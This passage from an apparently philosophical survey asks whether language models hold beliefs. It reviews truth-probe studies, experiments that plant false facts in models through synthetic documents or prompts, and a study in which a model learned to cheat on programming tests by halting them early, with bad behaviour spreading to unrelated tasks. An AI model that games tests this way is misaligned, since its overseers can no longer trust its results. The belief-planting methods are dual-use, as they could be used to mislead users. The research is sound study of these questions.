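Since then, some language models have been put to work as coding agents, which can write a program, test it, use a failed test to correct a mistake about what some part of it does, and rewrite that part. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world. But even after considering coding agents, they think it is still an open question whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

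They see several difficulties. A coding agent gets its goals from the user's instructions. Many agents also begin each session with no memory of the last one, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. The most serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a request can change what the model does. It is hard to say what a system believes if adding "please" to a request makes it switch from acting as though something were true to acting as though it were false.

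One reply is that the model has a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Another is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest a third, that the problem shrinks as models improve, since the strongest ones gave much the same answers however the researchers framed the decision. But those decisions were about whether to accept a bet, and the results may not hold for a model that spends a day working on a piece of software.

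Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the worry that a trained model can't change its beliefs because its weights are fixed. If a user corrects a model during a conversation, the correction becomes part of the model's input and can affect its later answers. So the model may have beliefs that respond to evidence within the conversation, even though its weights don't change.

Some agents keep written memories from one day to the next. *AI Wellbeing* describes a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants each run on a language model. Each inhabitant has a file in English of what it has seen and what it wants, and the model reads the important parts before planning the day. One inhabitant, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in the town, asked them what they would like to do there, and changed its plans to suit them.

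The paper argues that such agents have beliefs on almost any theory that doesn't require consciousness. The sentences in an agent's file can be true or false, and they help cause what the agent does in the way beliefs are supposed to. The paper also remarks that these agents have a language of thought of the kind Fodor described, and that it is English. Unlike the Hungarian encyclopedia, which its owner couldn't read, the file affects what the agent plans. If someone changed "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in an entry about the party, the agent would presumably invite its neighbours for the wrong day.

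The beliefs in Smallville seem to belong to the whole agent, including its file, rather than to the language model, which many agents share. An ordinary chatbot conversation has no such file to distinguish it from the thousands of others running on the same model.

### Whose belief?

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about 30 cases in every subject, five times per case, without naming a probability. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in a model's answers about one case came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. To predict a model's decisions, it therefore usually helps to know what it said in the same conversation. Its answers from another conversation about the same case also help, though often less.

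This suggests that part of the credence belongs to the model and part to the conversation. Every copy of a model has learned from the same text that kidney disease is more common in old people, but one copy may give more weight to a patient's age and another to his low blood pressure.

Philosophers have mostly looked for a single thing that has the beliefs. The trained model is one candidate, but it is the same in every conversation, including those in which it gives contradictory answers. It is also hard to attribute the beliefs to a particular computer. As the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out, a data centre in Vancouver may produce one reply, and others in Virginia and Texas the next two. One machine may also handle many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to something tied to the thread of a conversation, and that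 this thing has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

Birch thinks the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion, because only the written record connects one reply to the next. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply that much more connects them. As a language model reads or writes each word, it stores numbers that it can use for every later word. When Claude had to rhyme with a line about grabbing a carrot, a state standing for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the next line, and helped steer the line towards that word. If the service switched to another model halfway through, the new model would read the same words but might be steering its line towards "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that this conversation would involve two successive minds, where Chalmers sees a single thread.

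They also tested whether the stored numbers matter, using a conversation in which a model called Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to talk as if it were a conscious being. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. After they slightly altered the numbers it had stored for its earlier replies, without changing the text, it said it was a language model ten times out of ten. This was one model in one conversation, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the text carries over from one turn to the next.

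The result also suggests that the beliefs might belong to the character the model is playing. A helpful assistant and a self-declared ghost make different claims about themselves, and it may be easier to find a consistent set of beliefs in either of them than in a conversation that contains both. Some evidence even suggests that a model's inner signs of truth change with the character. Beckmann and Butlin offer a counterexample in Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most of us think he was the same man with a different character. Similarly, the ghost can still draw on everything the assistant learned earlier in the conversation.

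Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend ascribing beliefs to characters on interpretationist grounds. They imagine two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one of them as a queen. Ascribing beliefs to the queen helps to predict the game, but the two players' beliefs explain it better, so the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street deny that a language model relates to its character as the player relates to the queen. They think the character arises between the user and the model, and can therefore survive a move from one data centre to another. They don't argue that interpretationism is true, and a representationalist would still want to know which inner states carry the character's beliefs.

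Suppose a doctor describes the same patient to a chatbot in two separate conversations, and the chatbot puts the risk of kidney disease at 10 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other. If the beliefs belong to the model, they are inconsistent. If each conversation has its own beliefs, the two answers are like the opinions of two colleagues who disagree, and the doctor can present each conversation with the other's reasons and ask again, as she would with colleagues.

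## Language models trained to accept false facts

Researchers can't know in advance what a language model believes, if it believes anything, but they can choose a belief, try to give it to the model, and test how well they have succeeded. Falsehoods are best for this, because a model is unlikely to have picked them up already. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 falsehoods, including the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

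### Forty thousand documents about cake

Slocum and colleagues' main method was to train the model further on documents that treat the falsehood as true. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F. A language model then generated ideas for documents that might exist in such a world, such as textbooks, news reports and academic papers, and wrote and revised them. They trained another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without precautions like this mixing, the model tended to mention the planted fact when answering unrelated questions.

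They compared this method with two others. The first put the falsehood in the model's instructions without changing its weights, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The second, model editing, changed selected weights so that the model would complete particular sentences differently.

The first tests checked whether a model used the falsehood in tasks that didn't mention it, such as programming a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. The models trained on documents and those with persuasive instructions usually did these tasks as if the falsehood were true, but the edited models did not. Chalmers describes a similar weakness in earlier editing research. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it would advise people to fly to Rome to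 see the tower, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing the sentence "Rome has a tower called".

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but was much less likely to use the falsehood in other tasks. Repetition seems to be enough to teach a model to state a claim, while seeing the claim used in many contexts helps the model reason with it.

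The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. They also asked the models to find the mistake in a text that stated the falsehood, and had another language model argue against them. The models given persuasive instructions often abandoned the falsehood. Those trained on documents mostly kept asserting it, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. One model wrote that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

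This shows that the planted information was firmly fixed, but a belief should also respond to evidence. A cook who learned that somebody had filled her shelves with fake recipe books would at least look up the temperature elsewhere. Whether the documents attributed their claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody also made hardly any difference to the models.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on the models' activations for general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. For all but the most absurd falsehoods, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. But the probe did the same for models given persuasive instructions, which had often given in when challenged.

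A stricter test used a smaller model, in which the researchers had planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 topics at a time and tested them on the sixtieth. Because the truths had also come from artificial documents, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that a fact had been planted. For the models trained on documents, the results depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

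| Kind of falsehood | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held firm | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held firm | Missed three of five |
| Technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held firm | Mostly detected |
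| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Sometimes gave in | Detected |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model seems to have kept both the old law and the new one, and used whichever one the task prompted. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were similarly fragmented until he put them together.

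### Four standards

Much of this evidence depends on whether a truth probe detects what a model takes to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, each of which an inner state should meet to some degree before we call it belief-like.

The first is accuracy. On settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the state should usually match the facts, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. This still allows some false beliefs, such as ones about cake. Similarly, when we interpret a stranger's language, we start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, and only later work out where she is wrong.

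The second is coherence. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark a sentence and its paraphrase the same way. Otherwise we couldn't say what the model's view was.

Uniformity means the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then we couldn't use what we learned about cities to identify its beliefs about anything else.

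The last standard is use, which requires the model to rely on the state when it generates text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. The probes in the cake study provided no such evidence.

An early truth probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell met the first standard but not the second. It was more than 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. But its training sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. It had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

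Collin Burns and colleagues tried to detect truth with a probe without labeling which sentences were true. They looked for a pattern that classified a sentence and its negation in opposite ways. This is a form of coherence, but many properties other than truth share it. For example, "most people in the West believe this" also tends to hold of a sentence and not of its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was also fragile.

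Later probes did better but were still unreliable. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained in 2023. After training on statements that one number was larger or smaller than another, the probes were 97 per cent accurate at judging translations from Spanish. A classifier given only the wording did no better than chance, so the probes had detected something more general than phrasing. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the probe for one model was right 7 per cent of the time and the probe for a bigger model 55 per cent. Because 7 per cent is much worse than guessing, the first probe had evidently detected a real difference between the statements but reversed the labels.

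### Negations, typing errors and long conversations

Some of these failures may come from looking in the wrong part of the network. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of a Llama model, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences, but between the fourth and tenth layers they misclassified almost every negated sentence. Perhaps they were detecting only that Paris and France go together, which would make "Paris is not in Australia" look false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence well. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list were in Germany, probes picked up truth only in later layers.

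Choosing a better layer doesn't solve every problem. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, translating them into French or Spanish, or putting the words in the order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so that a failure wouldn't just be due to using a probe trained on the original wording. In all ten models they tested, true and false statements became harder to tell apart as the wording became less like ordinary text, even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. A person who knows that Paris is in France still knows it when the sentence says "Pariss", though she might struggle with a bad enough translation.

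Signs of truth can also reverse when the same question follows a different conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. They chose one that still worked after the model was told it was "opposite day" and should give wrong answers. Then they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot gradually came to describe itself as a god while discussing chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. By the end, the activations marked false answers about chakras as true and true ones as false. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. On general questions, such as whether sound can travel through empty space, its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent, and the signs of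 truth stayed much the same.

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that Gemma's beliefs had changed. They also gave it a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signs of truth in Gemma's activations switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story, easily recognisable as fiction, had much less effect. The activations may therefore show what is true according to the character the model is playing. This might also explain why the ordinary probe in the cake study labelled falsehoods that came only from instructions as true.

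If so, the answers about sound in space are better candidates for belief than those about consciousness, because they stay the same when the model changes character. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, but suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. People also change their minds during a conversation, but they don't usually switch back and forth each time the speaker changes.

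Planting a fact in a model doesn't avoid this difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the model has adopted a planted belief requires the same methods as checking any other belief. A model trained on the cake documents could still be playing the role of a baker from the world they describe.

### A log of thoughts

Even a reliable truth probe wouldn't tell us everything we want to know. A bank's AI system might believe that people from a certain district are often refused loans, or it might have the goal of refusing them. It would need the same concepts for either, so finding those concepts in its activations wouldn't tell the bank whether the system had the belief or the goal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* therefore argues that researchers should also try to read a system's attitudes, including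 what it believes, wants or merely supposes.

Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record these attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might begin with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, held with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log might never end, because there is no limit to tacit beliefs like Cynthia's about the bottles in her fridge. One solution is to record only the judgements that are active at a given moment. Chalmers would look for these in a neural network's activations, and for lasting beliefs in its weights.

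No existing method comes close to producing such a log. One popular method trains a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers used it to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and strengthening that feature made Claude keep bringing up the bridge. But a feature for the bridge isn't a belief about it, such as the belief that it is long. Other researchers have combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country to recover whole statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". This doesn't show whether the model believes the statement or is only supposing it. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it may leave out or misreport what led to the answer.

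The model in the cake experiment may treat some planted facts a little like suppositions, such as Anna's when she pictured her queen on another square. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their stricter probes relied on features that are active in hypothetical scenarios. But the probe also relied on how normal a text seemed, and the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. It may partly have been detecting the documents' style, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the planted facts.

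### The capital of Canada

A fact in a model's instructions looks like a good example of a supposition, because the model can go along with it for one conversation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to turn such suppositions into something more like beliefs. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about many falsehoods, and put the relevant falsehood in a labelled space before each document. Then they put a new falsehood in that space, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked the model how far above sea level Canada's capital is.

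Before this training, the model often went along with the falsehood but nearly always said that it came from the instructions. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the falsehood without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9 per cent to 65 per cent after training on 100 falsehoods, and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

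Mentioning a source isn't always a sign of doubt. Someone who says "According to the timetable, the train leaves at six" probably believes it. But the original model's activations also showed signs of disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were much more common when the original model dealt with a falsehood than when it had no planted fact. In the retrained model, they were no more common for falsehoods than for truths.

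When a user insisted that it was wrong, the retrained model still gave in more easily than models with the same falsehood trained into their weights. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded it for using the falsehood without mentioning its source. After that, it was harder to talk out of the falsehood, but still easier than the models trained on a single falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the reward may have taught the model not to mention the source without making it believe the falsehood more deeply.

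However, training a falsehood into the weights made models much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. The model with the labelled space mostly kept this ability.

### What a belief does to later learning

Beliefs also affect what people learn from experience. A girl who knows that bluffing is part of poker can learn to bluff well without becoming a liar. If she thought bluffing was cheating, learning it might change how she saw herself, and she might start to cheat at other things.

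A language model that learns to cheat on programming tests, for instance by making its program stop before the tests run, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during this training that cheating is acceptable in this setting can largely prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether teaching a model that idea beforehand would also work. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards, the model spoke well of cheating, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating answers more than before.

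The researchers then trained the model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, where cheating was rewarded. Bad behaviour spread further than in models that had never seen the documents. It should not have spread if the planted idea had worked like the girl's belief about bluffing. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

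In another experiment, the documents linked cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. This time, learning to cheat did strengthen the preference. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and more documents might have overridden the old link. Also, "cheating is acceptable" is a value judgement, and training a model on a false fact, such as a wrong oven temperature, might have different results. But their model had passed much the same behavioural tests as the one trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, so passing those tests doesn't guarantee that a planted idea will have all the effects of a belief.

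### Planted memories

People also accept plausible falsehoods more readily than absurd ones. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, 20 people heard from a relative about childhood events that had not happened to them. Three came to remember being lost in a shopping centre, but none remembered being given an enema.

Correcting a falsehood that people have accepted may not remove all of the falsehood's effects. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke. Like the model with two laws of gravity, they gave different answers depending on the question.

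A model's weights are fairly similar to long-term memory. Anna believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep, and a model's weights hold what it has learned even when nobody is using it. The text of a conversation resembles working memory less closely. Working memory is the small store that people use to keep a phone number in mind while they dial. It holds only a few things, and people lose them within seconds if distracted, whereas a model can have a whole book in its current text and consult any sentence of it, much as a person can with a book open on a desk.

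People also move information from one store to the other. If a colleague tells Anna at lunch that the office will close on Friday, she will probably still know it the next morning. An ordinary chatbot can use the same news for the rest of the conversation, but won't have it in the next one unless some record carries it over. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953, was in a somewhat similar position. He could keep a number in mind by repeating it, but soon after being distracted he would forget that anyone had given him one. Nobody doubted that he had beliefs about the world he had known before the operation and about the person talking to him. So a model's inability to keep what it learns in conversation doesn't show that it has no beliefs.

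The difference Shanahan pointed out matters more here, because a person who has read only false recipes can still smell a cake burning and turn the oven down.
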